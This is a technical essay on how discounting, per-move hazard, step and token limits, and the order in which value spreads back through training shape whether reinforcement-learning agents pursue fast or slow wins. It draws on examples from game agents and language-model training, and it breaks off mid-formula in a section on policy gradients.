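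Average reward suits repeated tasks, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* recommends it over discounting for tasks that run in cycles. But it is less widely used, and Naik, who develops learning methods for it in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, describes it as under-studied. It would also be the wrong objective for most games. A chess program in a tournament plays a fixed number of games, so it gains nothing by losing 40% of them quickly.

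### Discount factors in well-known agents

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the agent received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. They left out the discount so that the reward would "accurately reflect the true goal of winning games".

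AlphaStar wasn't trained only to win, though. It first learned to imitate human games, and a penalty later discouraged it from straying too far from that style. Some training games also gave extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game. If AlphaStar wins quickly, that may be because it learned from human play.

OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the game Dota 2, used a discount factor, γ, which OpenAI raised from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one long training run. The discount applies at every step and the agents act several times per second, so this small change has a large effect. A reward loses half its value for every 46 seconds of delay at 0.998, and for every five minutes at 0.9997. At the start of a 40-minute game, a win at the end would count for about 0.004 of its full value at the higher setting and less than a trillionth at the lower.

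The designers could start with such a short horizon because OpenAI Five also earned handcrafted rewards during the game. With a reward only at the end, the agents would have had almost nothing to learn from in the opening. Even the final setting leaves some time pressure, since delaying a nearby victory by ten seconds reduces its value by about 2.3%. It would be hard to attribute the team's speed to this pressure alone, because the handcrafted rewards may also have encouraged fast or slow play.

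The Generals.io agent, TD-Gammon and the AlphaZero-style Hex agent also had γ = 1, while the Pokémon agent, which earned rewards along the way, had γ = 0.997. In this small group, the agents with frequent intermediate rewards had a discount, and those rewarded mainly for the final result did not. Discounting therefore cannot explain any tendency of the undiscounted agents to win quickly.

### When γ is close to 1

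A designer who wants quick wins without giving up many games might choose a γ just below 1. This works if the values are exact, because any discount makes the shorter of two certain wins worth more. But a neural network only estimates the values. The advantage of winning in 3 moves instead of 9 is 0.057 at γ = 0.99, 0.006 at 0.999 and 0.0006 at 0.9999. If the network's estimates can be off by 0.01 in either direction, it will still rank the two wins correctly at 0.99 but may reverse them at 0.999. Errors that shift both estimates by the same amount don't affect the ranking, so the ranking depends on how well the network can compare similar positions.

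Lowering the discount factor γ doesn't create a strong preference for speed when the win is far away. The difference in return between winning in T moves and in T + 1 is γ^T × (1 − γ). This is largest at γ = T/(T + 1), where it is roughly 0.37/T. If the win is 10 moves away, one move of delay lowers the return by at most about 0.035, whatever the discount factor. At 100 moves the limit is 0.0037. An agent can therefore learn from discounting to finish a game promptly much more easily than it can learn to play an efficient opening.

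Search can also keep a discount from producing faster wins. In the earlier example of an AlphaZero-style search, the immediate win needed a lead of about 0.1 over the slack move to get as many simulations. At γ = 0.99, delaying the win by one move lowers its value by only about 0.01, so the program would still play the slack move. A lead that small might gradually change the priors over many rounds of training, but the discount alone wouldn't determine the choice.

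Denis describes a related problem in long tasks with rare rewards. In his example, an agent can stay where it is and collect a tiny reward, ε, on every step, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 on every step. Staying has the higher discounted value whenever ε is greater than γ^H. With ε = 0.1 and H = 100, γ has to be above about 0.977 for walking to have the higher value. Just above that threshold the two options have nearly equal values, so a small error can still lead the agent to stay. Denis concludes that even someone who knew the threshold could end up with a policy that earns far less than the best one.

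Higher discount factors can also make learning less reliable. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) tested TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, on a task with a fixed time limit. TD3 performed best at a γ of about 0.99 and worse above that, even though the sum of rewards was finite and a larger γ was closer to the true objective. The paper suggests that practical algorithms have a maximum workable discount factor. That maximum can't always be 0.99, since AlphaStar and the Generals.io agent learned successfully at γ = 1.

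The best discount factor can depend on the reward, even when the only goal is speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a network to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it ran, and judged the result by running time. With one version of the reward, the two highest of five discount factors, 0.9998 and 1, were the most robust on three of four problem sizes. With another, larger discount factors tended to produce slower runs.

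## Time pressure from step limits and from the risk of mistakes

The risk of mistakes or a step limit can give an undiscounted agent a reason to win quickly, even if its reward has no term for time.

### A risk on every move

Suppose an agent is winning, but each further move it makes has a probability h of spoiling the win. If it needs T more moves to win, it succeeds with probability (1 − h)^T. At h = 0.01, a 10-move win succeeds 90% of the time and a 50-move win 61%. If every spoiled game ends in a draw, the position has the same value as a certain win in T moves would have with a discount factor of 1 − h.

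*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) derives the same link between hazard and discounting in continuous time. When an agent has both a discount factor γ and a per-move hazard h, each extra move multiplies the value of the win by γ(1 − h), which is 0.9801 when γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01.

If spoiled games count as losses, the value becomes 2(1 − h)^T − 1. The order of preference stays the same, but the differences in value double. At h = 0.01, a 3-move win is worth 0.11 more than a 9-move win, up from 0.06.

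Discounting changes the agent's objective, so the agent may give up some wins to finish sooner. When each move carries a risk of a mistake, finishing sooner raises the agent's win rate. An agent rewarded only for winning can therefore learn to hurry by learning how often it wins from each position. The losing side has an incentive to prolong the game, because every extra move gives the winning side another chance to make a mistake.

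This pressure fades as the agent improves. Reducing h from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the advantage of winning in 3 moves instead of 9 about a hundred times smaller. The hazard therefore explains quick wins by fairly good agents better than quick wins by nearly perfect ones, which is consistent with the strong Hex agent's slack moves. Even at h = 0.01, one slack move lowers the value by only about 0.02 if a mistake loses the game. That is far less than the lead of about 0.1 that the immediate win needed in the earlier tree-search example.

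### Where the risk comes from

One source of mistakes is exploration, the random moves that many algorithms make during training to discover better ones. Whether they create time pressure depends on the algorithm. Sarsa, a standard method, updates its values using the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is random. Q-learning uses the best available next move instead, so its values leave out the damage that later random moves do.

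artint.info's *On-Policy Learning* shows the difference in a small grid world. With 20% exploration, Sarsa values going right from one square at 9.27 and going up at 7.90. With 10% exploration, going up is better, by 13.95 to 13.04. Lecture slides from UBC (2021) explain the preference for going right in a version of this example: it avoids a square where the agent risks a reward of −100. Q-learning prefers going up, by 23.28 to 19.48. A preference that comes from exploration can therefore disappear when training reduces the number of random moves.

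The agent's own errors also create time pressure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied a constant hazard to language-model agents on 170 software and reasoning tasks from the research organisation METR. In this model, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so doubling the task's length squares the success rate. The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a human 59 minutes. From this, a constant hazard predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks, while METR estimated that the agent reached 80% on 15-minute tasks.

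But data of this kind can't establish that the hazard is constant. Suppose half of all games have no hazard and the other half have h = 0.02. The average chance of surviving 50 moves is then 68%, compared with 61% if every game had h = 0.01. The games that last longest are mostly those with no hazard, so the hazard seems to fall during the game even though it is constant in each one.

Ord later concluded that the agents' hazard does decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same kind of curve even if the hazard within each task were constant or rising. Zhao also ran four experiments with two language models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. The error rate in these experiments depended on total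 task length, so a single h would not describe both versions. These tasks have no opponent and the studies do not count game moves, so they don't provide a value of h for game-playing agents.

The remaining source is chance in the game itself. A backgammon player can make the best move every time and still lose a good position to the dice, so better play removes errors but not this risk.

### When the slow route is safer

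A hazard is exactly equivalent to a discount only if every move carries the same risk. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes more generally that a fixed γ may describe random endings badly when they depend on the state or the action. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each state and action its own probability of continuing, so the discount varies along the route.

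An undiscounted agent should choose the route with the lowest total risk, even if it isn't the shortest. A 10-move route with a 1% risk of failure per move succeeds 90% of the time. A 50-move route is better if its risk is below about 0.2% per move.

In cliff walking, a standard exercise from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Baeldung explains that the Sarsa algorithm treats the edge as risky because its own random moves may take the agent over it. The usual version penalizes every move, but the conflict between a short path and a safe one remains without that penalty.

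Suppose the short path includes 11 moves right beside the edge, each move has a 10% chance of going in a random one of four directions, and a fall loses the game. The agent then survives the short path about 76% of the time. On a path one row further back, the agent falls only if it takes two bad steps close together, so it survives about 99% of the time. A win-only reward therefore favors this longer path.

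Waiting can also raise an agent's chance of winning in a level position, because the opponent may make a mistake. It can't do so in a position that is already won, where the chance is already 100%. Suppose that in each round of quiet play the opponent has a 2% chance of making a losing mistake and the agent has a 1% chance. An agent that keeps waiting wins about two thirds of its games and loses the rest, for an average reward of about 0.33. A sharp attack that wins 60% of the time and loses 40% averages only 0.2. Waiting is therefore the better plan, even though it takes about 33 rounds on average and the attack might settle the game in a few moves.

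In self-play, both players' error rates normally fall together, so waiting for a mistake may take longer and longer.

### Winning before the cut-off

When unfinished games count as draws, an agent that can't lose and whose rewards aren't discounted maximises its chance of winning within the step limit. If nearly all of its wins come well before the step limit, the limit gives it almost no reason to win faster.

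In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the step limit for language-model agents that carried out tasks in simulated everyday apps. The agents received a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, including when they reached the limit. Raising the limit from 10 steps to 30 increased the score from about 17% to about 60%, but limits between 30 and 60 gave similar results. The limit therefore restricted success mainly when it was below 30 steps. The results don't show whether agents with a looser limit also took longer over tasks they could finish quickly.

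*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents with a reward only for success and compared fixed step limits. The agent limited to 10 steps used fewer and fewer steps as training continued, while the runs of the agent limited to 30 became longer and its exploration aimless. The final success rate was 59.1% with the 10-step limit and 45.2% with the 30-step limit.

The training method taught the agent to imitate only successful runs, so the step limit removed long successes from the training data without penalizing them. In a separate test, an agent trained with a limit of 5 steps often stopped too early, even when later allowed many more.

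A step limit that is too low can prevent an agent from learning tasks that need more steps. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), a 10-step limit lowered success by 6.3 and 6.7 percentage points on two sets of longer web tasks. Training with a 15-step limit worked better than starting with 30, but raising the limit from 15 to 30 during training worked best. *Thinking vs. Doing* also got its best result, 64.8%, by raising the limit during training.

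A step limit can also affect learning by changing how often the agent starts again. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a long limit gives an untrained agent more time to reach the goal by chance, but also lets it stay stuck for longer in unhelpful states. In the paper's robot-control tasks, the limits that let the untrained agent reach the goal most often also tended to produce the best final performance. Those tasks penalise time directly, so the limit is only a training aid.

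### The Queue of Cars

A step limit can make an agent faster and more reckless. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a task in which the agent drives behind a slow queue of cars and gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit nine slots ahead. If it stays in the queue, it advances one slot with probability 0.5 on each step. If it tries to overtake, it advances with probability 0.8, crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays where it is. A crash ends the game without a reward.

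With no step limit, an agent that always stays in the queue is certain to reach the exit, taking 18 steps on average. An agent that always overtakes gets past each slot with probability 0.8/0.9 = 8/9, since it can keep trying until it advances or crashes. It has to do this nine times, so its chance of success is (8/9)^9, or about 35%. Its successful runs take 10 steps on average.

Now suppose the game stops after 12 steps. The cautious agent succeeds only if the queue moves at least nine times in 12 steps, which has a probability of 299/4,096, or 7.3%. The overtaking agent can afford at most three steps without moving, so its probability of success is

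0.8^9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.165) = 33.8%.

The four terms in brackets account for runs with zero, one, two and three such steps.

| Step limit | Always stay in the queue | Always overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.3% | 33.8% |
| 16 | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| 24 | 92.4% | 34.6% |
| 30 | 99.2% | 34.6% |
| None | 100% | 34.6% |

Overtaking is the better of these two policies when the limit is 15 steps or fewer, but staying in the queue is better once the limit reaches 16. With a limit of 30 steps, the cautious agent almost always succeeds, so it has little to gain from speed. A discount could also make overtaking better when there is no limit, but only if γ were below about 0.86.

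An agent that can see how many steps remain can do better than either fixed policy. Suppose it is one slot from the exit. With one step left, it should overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for staying in the queue. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake on the last step if it still needs to, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking on both steps. From the start of the 12-step game, an agent that plays optimally reaches the exit about 40% of the time. It begins by overtaking and switches to the queue when it has enough steps left.

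### When the agent can't see the time left

Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this task with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to base their choices on both the time and their position. Without that information, different training runs settled on different inferior strategies. An agent that must commit to one action for each slot does best in 12 steps by overtaking every time, so not seeing the time reduces its best chance from about 40% to 34%.

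If an agent can't see how many moves it has left, the cut-off is effectively random to it, which can create time pressure even when there is plenty of time. Suppose an agent reaches a won position with anywhere from 1 to 100 moves left, all equally likely. It would finish a 3-move win in time in 98% of these cases and a 9-move win in 92%. If a win counts as 1 and an unfinished game as 0, each extra move lowers the expected value by 0.01, the same as a penalty of 0.01 per move. An agent that could see it had 50 moves left would value the two wins equally.

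The apparent risk of a cut-off also changes with the agent's behaviour. If the agent starts winning sooner, it reaches the same positions with more time left and meets the limit less often, so the values it is trying to estimate change during training. Pardo and colleagues compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks and found that the version without it was often unstable without discounting (γ = 1). Those tasks give rewards throughout an episode, so the size of the effect may differ in win-only games.

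### Ending a game or only interrupting it

The effect of a step limit also depends on how the algorithm values the last position before the cut-off. If it treats the game as finished, the position counts as 0, even if its estimated value was 0.95. The algorithm can instead bootstrap from that estimate, as if play had continued, and count the position as 0.95.

Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping and recommend it when the limit exists only for training. They used it to train a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of 200 steps, and the robot then hopped for at least a million steps. In a win-only game, the method removes most of the pressure to finish before the cut-off, because the agent still gets credit for the estimated value of a game that is interrupted.

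Standard software makes this distinction. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a widely used library that reports a natural ending as termination and a time-based one as truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), a newer package for fast training, gives a terminated state no future value but lets the user supply an estimated value for a truncated one. Two agents with the same reward and step limit can therefore have different incentives if their designers handled truncation differently.

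Bootstrapping depends on accurate value estimates. Suppose an agent keeps a win available but never takes it, and the network's value estimate for the position is 1. If training bootstraps at the cut-off, the agent gets full credit for a win it would never have completed, and the estimate stays at 1. If training scores the unfinished game as 0, the estimate falls and the agent learns that delaying lowers its return. For an undiscounted agent, removing an artificial time limit can therefore remove the evidence that it is stalling.

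### Draw rules as clocks

Some limits are part of the game's rules, and an algorithm should treat these as real endings. In chess, a player can claim a draw when fifty moves by each side have passed without a capture or pawn move, or when the same position occurs for the third time. These rules give an undiscounted agent a deadline for making progress, although a capture or pawn move restarts the fifty-move count.

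The fifty-move rule usually sets a loose deadline. AlphaZero took 20 moves to win with a king and rook against a lone king, which was slow but well within the limit. The repetition rule stops an agent from repeating the same positions indefinitely, but it doesn't require the fastest win. To account for either rule, the agent needs to know the relevant history, because the same arrangement of pieces can be a certain win with 40 moves left before the fifty-move limit and a draw with two left.

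### Token limits as a test

Language models allow a more direct test of how step limits affect length, because researchers can change only how they handle cut-off answers during training. The model writes its reasoning as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It typically gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, including when it reaches the token limit before finishing. This resembles a win-only game with a step limit but without an opponent.

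The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) expresses the expected reward as the probability of finishing within the token limit multiplied by the accuracy of finished answers, so the model can increase its reward by raising either one. In one training run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, around 40% of answers were initially cut off. Over the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose mainly because more answers finished in time, even though the accuracy of finished answers fell.

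The report then compares three ways of handling cut-off answers, with the other settings unchanged. The share of cut-off answers fell when they counted as failures and rose when training ignored them completely. A third version didn't update the model on cut-off answers but still included their scores in the baseline for judging the others, and its results were in between. This is good evidence that scoring unfinished answers as failures caused much of the shortening.

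The shorter answers were no less accurate when the models later had 32,000 tokens available. In the run that counted cut-offs as failures, average length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with similar accuracy. But *DAPO* (2025) warns that such a penalty adds noise to training, since sound reasoning can score badly only because it is long.

Tighter limits produce shorter answers, but not in proportion. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model whose answers initially averaged 10,355 tokens. Training with a 4,000-token limit reduced the average to 5,232, and a 2,000-token limit reduced it to 4,650. Lowering the limit from 4,000 to 2,000 in stages reduced it to 3,574, with average accuracy at 57.4%, compared with 56.8% before training. The averages can exceed the training limits because the tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens, but the model still gave shorter answers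 than before training. The model was also told the limit during training, so the instruction may have contributed to the change.

### Small search agents

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in an agent that acts over several turns. The agent is a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward depended only on the final answer and had no term for length, but each attempt had to end within 10 turns and 8,192 tokens. An attempt that ran out of tokens produced no answer and scored 0.

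Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards. The exact-match reward gave 1 only if the answer matched a reference answer word for word. The F1 reward gave partial credit for overlapping words. The third added a small minimum score for wrong answers in a valid format. They trained three runs with each reward, and the longest run of each type made one full pass through the training data.

| Reward in the longest runs | Searches per attempt | Tokens per attempt | Attempts cut off by the token limit |
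|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 6.6 → 3.4 | 6,435 → 3,694 | 63% → 1% |
| F1 with minimum score | 6.5 → 4.3 | 6,360 → 4,730 | 63% → 1% |
| Exact match | 6.5 → 6.2 | 6,380 → 6,031 | 62% → 36% |

Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the token limit worked as a hidden length penalty. With partial credit, finishing in time usually earns something. Under exact match, a wrong answer scores 0, just like an unfinished one, so a weak agent gains much less from finishing. Exact match is the closest of the three rewards to a win-only reward. In the longest run, the agent trained with it made fewer searches partway through training, but later returned almost to its starting level.

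The evidence for this explanation is correlational. In every run, the share of attempts that hit the token limit rose and fell almost exactly with the share that produced no valid answer. Training reward also tended to be higher when fewer attempts hit the limit. But Jayadas and colleagues didn't vary the limit, and they note that the model's earlier training may already have favored concise searching. The averages also include failed attempts, so part of the fall in searches may come from fewer runaway attempts rather than correct answers found in fewer steps.

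Jayadas and colleagues compared stages of training within each of the nine runs, and in seven of them, accuracy on held-out questions tended to rise with the number of searches. The F1 agent in the longest run ended with fewer searches and much higher accuracy than it started with, but nothing in the study suggests that searching less caused the improvement.

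## How the reward for winning spreads back to earlier moves

An agent that uses bootstrapping learns the value of the last move in a won game before it learns the value of the first. So for a while, it gives higher estimates to positions close to a win than to positions further away, even at γ = 1 and with no risk of mistakes.

### A corridor with three positions

Suppose an agent can only move forward along a corridor, from A to B, from B to C and from C to a win, which gives a reward of 1. Its estimate for each position starts at 0. After each move, it shifts its estimate for the position it just left towards a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the next position. With a learning rate of 0.5, it shifts the estimate halfway to the target.

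In the first game, the moves from A and B don't change any estimates, because they earn no reward and lead to positions with an estimate of 0. The winning move raises C's estimate to 0.5. In the second game, B's estimate rises halfway towards the 0.5 that C had after the first game, reaching 0.25. A's estimate doesn't rise until the third game.

| Wins so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
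| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Limit at γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit at γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

All rows but the last are for γ = 1. In the last row, a win T moves away counts as γ^(T − 1).

After three wins, an undiscounted agent that could step into either A or C would choose C, because 0.875 is more than 0.125, and so head for the nearest win it has already reached. Early in training, it can therefore behave just like a discounted agent. By the tenth win, the gap between the two values has shrunk to about 0.05, and it keeps shrinking towards 0. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.19 remains however long the agent trains.

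### A short route and a long one

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier choice between a win in 3 moves and a win in 9. At γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for the first move of a T-move route after n wins by that route equals the chance of at least T heads in n coin tosses. After 10 wins by each route, the estimate for the first move is 0.945 on the short route and 0.011 on the long one. After 20 wins by each, the estimates are 0.9998 and 0.748, and after 30 the long route's is 0.992.

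An agent that always picks the move with the highest estimate won't practise both routes equally, though. Suppose it breaks ties at random and follows each chosen route to the end. The estimate for the short route's first move rises above 0 after three wins by that route, and the estimate for the long route's first move after nine. From then on, the agent never tries the other route, whose estimate is still 0. It settles on the long route only if it picks that route nine times before picking the short one three times, which has a probability of 3.3%. If it instead breaks ties by taking the first move on a list, and the long route comes first, it settles on the long route every time.

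Some algorithms look several moves ahead before updating, which spreads the reward faster but weakens the short route's head start. With three-move updates, the value of the first move rises after one win on the short route and after three on the long route, so the agent settles on the long route 12.5% of the time. If the agent instead updates every position towards the final result of the game, the first move's value rises to 0.5 after a single win on either route. The agent then keeps whichever route it picked first, which is the long one half the time.

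This lock-in depends on the agent never exploring. If it sometimes tries the other route, both estimates approach 1. In exact arithmetic the short route could keep a tiny lead, but a computer using standard double-precision numbers rounds the estimate for position C to exactly 1 after 54 wins. The estimates for the other positions reach 1 soon afterwards, and the routes tie again.

### Short routes that appear and then disappear

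*Finding minimal action sequences with a simple evaluation of actions* (Shah and Gurney, 2014) tested several update rules on a 12 × 12 grid. The agent could step in any of eight directions and needed at least 8 moves to reach the goal. The only reward was 20 points for getting there, with no discount and no penalty per move. A trial ended after 115 steps if the agent hadn't arrived.

One agent used one-step updates. A second updated every move towards the final result at the same rate. A third also updated towards the final result, but it updated each move at only 70% of the rate of the move after it. It therefore updated the first move at about 8% of the rate of the last move on an 8-move route, and at about 0.1% on a 20-move route.

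The one-step agent took the shortest route, apart from occasional random moves, from about trial 400 to trial 2,000. The agent with the fading update did so from about trial 400 to trial 11,000. Both agents' routes then grew longer again and were still lengthening when training ended at 200,000 trials. The agent that updated all its moves equally reached the goal reliably but never learned a short route. Agents penalized for every move learned short routes and kept them.

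The step limit alone can't explain why the other two agents learned short routes. It gave every agent some incentive to finish quickly, but the agent with equal updates never learned a short route.

The agents chose moves by a softmax rule, which makes a move more likely the more its estimate exceeds the others. At Shah and Gurney's setting, a lead of 5 points made one move 28 times as likely as another, but a lead of half a point only 1.4 times as likely. As training continued, the estimates for all moves approached 20, so the leads disappeared and the agents moved more and more at random. An agent that always picked the highest estimate would have kept its short route for longer.

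### Finding the first win

Value can't spread back until the agent has won at least once. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) examines how many moves a Q-learning agent needs to reach a goal for the first time in an environment it knows nothing about, where each move always has the same effect. In the basic version, the learning rate is 1 and the agent always picks the move with the highest estimated value.

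Earlier work had concluded that reaching the goal for the first time could take a number of moves exponential in the number of positions, n. Koenig (1997) explains why in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*. If only the goal gives a reward and all estimates start at 0, every update before the first success leaves the estimate at 0, so the agent can't tell which moves it has already tried. It wanders at random if it breaks ties randomly, and may go in circles forever if it breaks them by a fixed rule.

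An agent that moves at random can take a very long time to reach its goal. For example, on each rung of a ladder, one move might take the agent up a rung and the other drop it back to the ground. If it picks between them at random, it needs 2,046 moves on average to climb 10 rungs and about 2.1 million to climb 20.

A penalty of 1 per move changes this, even if reaching the goal earns no reward. The first time the agent makes a move, that move's estimate falls below 0, so the agent prefers untried moves to repeating it. Koenig and Simmons proved that the number of moves before the first success then grows no faster than n³, where n is the number of positions. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, they add that no method that starts without knowledge of the environment has a better worst-case growth rate. In their example, any such method can need at least (n³ − n)/6 moves if every tie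 is broken the wrong way, or 35,990 moves for 60 positions.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared a reward given only at the goal with a penalty for each step, on a line of 60 positions with γ = 0.95. The agent learned more quickly to head for the goal with the penalty. The smallest difference in value between the right move and the wrong one was 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with the penalty. A line is an easy test, because an agent moving at random reaches the far end in about 3,500 moves on average.

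The problem is even milder in many board games. Every game of Hex, for example, has a winner, so self-play produces a result in the first game. The exponential case matters more in games where weak players can move pieces back and forth indefinitely.

### Why optimistic starting values act like a penalty

Changing the starting estimates also works, without the penalty. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) shows that the n³ bound also holds for a reward given only at the goal if γ is below 1 and every estimate starts at 1, the most the agent could ever get.

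At γ = 0.9, when the agent tries a move into a position with an estimate of 1, the move's own estimate falls to 0.9. It can later fall to 0.81 and so on, while untried moves stay at 1. Multiplying by 0.9 puts the moves in the same order as subtracting 1 does. Koenig makes this correspondence exact by taking logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into repeated subtraction. Estimates of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 correspond to −1, −2 and −3 in an undiscounted game with a penalty of 1 per move. If the agents in the two games break ties the same way, they make identical moves until they reach the goal.

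The equivalence holds only with a discount. At γ = 1, a move into a position worth 1 is still worth 1, so no estimate falls and the agent wanders as before. Starting the estimates above 1 can be worse. Suppose they all start at 2, and the agent can either win at once or make a waiting move that leads back to the same position. The waiting move keeps its estimate of 2 because the position it leads to is also estimated at 2. Winning lowers the winning move's estimate to 1, so after one win the agent waits forever.

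Starting estimates also affect which route the agent keeps. For example, an agent that always picks the move with the highest estimate may find the 9-move win first and repeat it.

| Starting estimate | γ | 9-move win, eventually | 3-move win, still untried | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Keeps the 9-move win |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0 | Keeps the 9-move win |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 1 | Tries the 3-move win and ends up keeping it |
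| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Leaves the choice to tie-breaking |

Discounting alone doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the faster win, because the agent also needs a reason to try the moves that lead to it. When a loss counts as −1, a starting estimate of 0 is too low for a winning player and too high for a losing one. The winning player is therefore more likely to stick with the first good route it finds.

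In *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and DeJong show how strong this effect can be when chance affects the moves. Their agents could head for an easy goal worth 1 or a harder one worth 10. Two agents with low starting estimates quickly settled on the easy goal and took extremely long to switch, even though 10% of their choices were exploratory. An agent that explored purely at random learned the better route sooner, and one with optimistic estimates learned it much sooner still. In a simpler task with only one goal, however, an agent with low but non-zero estimates learned somewhat faster than the optimistic one.

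### The first win and the final route

The n³ bound applies only to the number of moves an agent makes before it first reaches the goal, not to the length of the route it eventually follows. An agent can reach the goal early and then keep repeating a long route, or search for a long time and end up with the shortest one. Koenig and Simmons (1992), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning Applied to Finding Shortest Paths*, treat reaching a goal and finding the shortest paths from all positions as separate problems.

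*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that measure these things separately. The Q-learning agents moved through grids with obstacles and received a penalty for every step, so the results show how the measures can diverge, but not what a win-only reward does. On an open grid, an agent that moved at random found the goal sooner than one that always picked the move it estimated to be best. On some smaller grids with more obstacles, less random agents found it sooner.

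On another grid, the agent that never explored was the quickest to learn the length of the shortest route from the start. It took 0.17 seconds of computing time, compared with 1.28 seconds for the fully random agent. But in 100 runs it never learned the correct values for every position, while the fully random agent always did.

That gap led to some very long routes when Georgiev and colleagues made one move in a thousand go wrong. The agent without exploration still learned the correct value for the starting position in every run, but its test routes ranged from 64 to 27,731 steps. None of the agents that explored needed more than 67 steps. A stray move had probably pushed the agent without exploration into a part of the grid where its estimates were poor. An agent that has practised only one quick win could have the same trouble against an opponent who plays unexpected moves.

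### Whether the preference can last

Without discounting (γ = 1), value spreads back to the first moves of short wins sooner than to those of long wins, but this gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer short wins. If the agent keeps exploring and learning, and every route is certain to win, its value estimates for the routes eventually become equal. The strong Hex agent was in roughly this situation when it wasted moves.

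The preference can still persist if something stops the estimates for longer routes from catching up. An agent that always picks the option with the best estimate may never take the longer route often enough to raise its estimated value. Training may also end, or the learning rate may fall to nearly zero, while short routes still have higher estimates. Shah and Gurney, who were interested in how animals learn, concluded that a separate process would have to weaken learning once the short route was established. In their experiment, stopping the one-step agent at trial 1,000 would have left it with a stable habit of taking the shortest route that its reward alone would not explain.

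Large games may prolong the period in which closer wins look better than more distant ones, because agents keep reaching positions they have rarely or never seen, and value may not have spread to all of them. But a neural network uses the same weights for every position, so raising its estimate for one position can raise its estimates for similar ones further from the win, which would shorten that period.

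TD-Gammon used bootstrapping, so the spread of value may have helped to shorten its very long early games, though better play would have shortened them anyway. AlphaZero-style training normally moves every estimate towards the final result, so early moves in short wins don't gain value sooner than those in long wins. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to explain why the xiangqi agent's self-play games became shorter on average and then longer again, even though a fading preference for short wins would produce a similar pattern.

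## Why policy-gradient training can reinforce short wins more

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's move probabilities directly. After a batch of games, they raise the probability of moves from won games and lower the probability of moves from lost games. PPO, the algorithm in the Queue of Cars experiment, is a policy-gradient method, as are many of the methods for training language models to reason. AlphaZero-style programs instead train their networks to match the visit counts of a search.

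### The exact gradient has no term for length

With a win-only reward and no discounting, the agent's objective is its average result. The gradient is the small change in the network's weights that raises this average fastest. It equals the average, over many games, of

(result − baseline) × [∇ log π(move 1) + ∇ log π(move 2) + … + ∇ log π(move T)].

Here π(move) is the probability the policy gave to the move it played, and ∇ log π(move) is the change in weights that makes that move more probable. The baseline is a reference level, such as the average result. Subtracting it from the result gives the advantage, and this reduces noise in the gradient without changing the gradient on average.

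*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for language models and concludes that it should not divide by length. A longer game adds more terms to the sum, but each move gets the same weight as a move in a short game with the same result.

Suppose an agent always wins, taking a 3-move route in 30% of its games and a 9-move route in the other 70%. For a standard two-way choice, each short win pushes the preference for the short route up by 0.7, and each long win pushes it down by 0.3. Since 30% × 0.7 equals 70% × 0.3, the pushes cancel on average. In general, if the agent takes the short route with probability p, the average push towards it is

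p × (1 − p) × (win rate on the short route − win rate on the long route).

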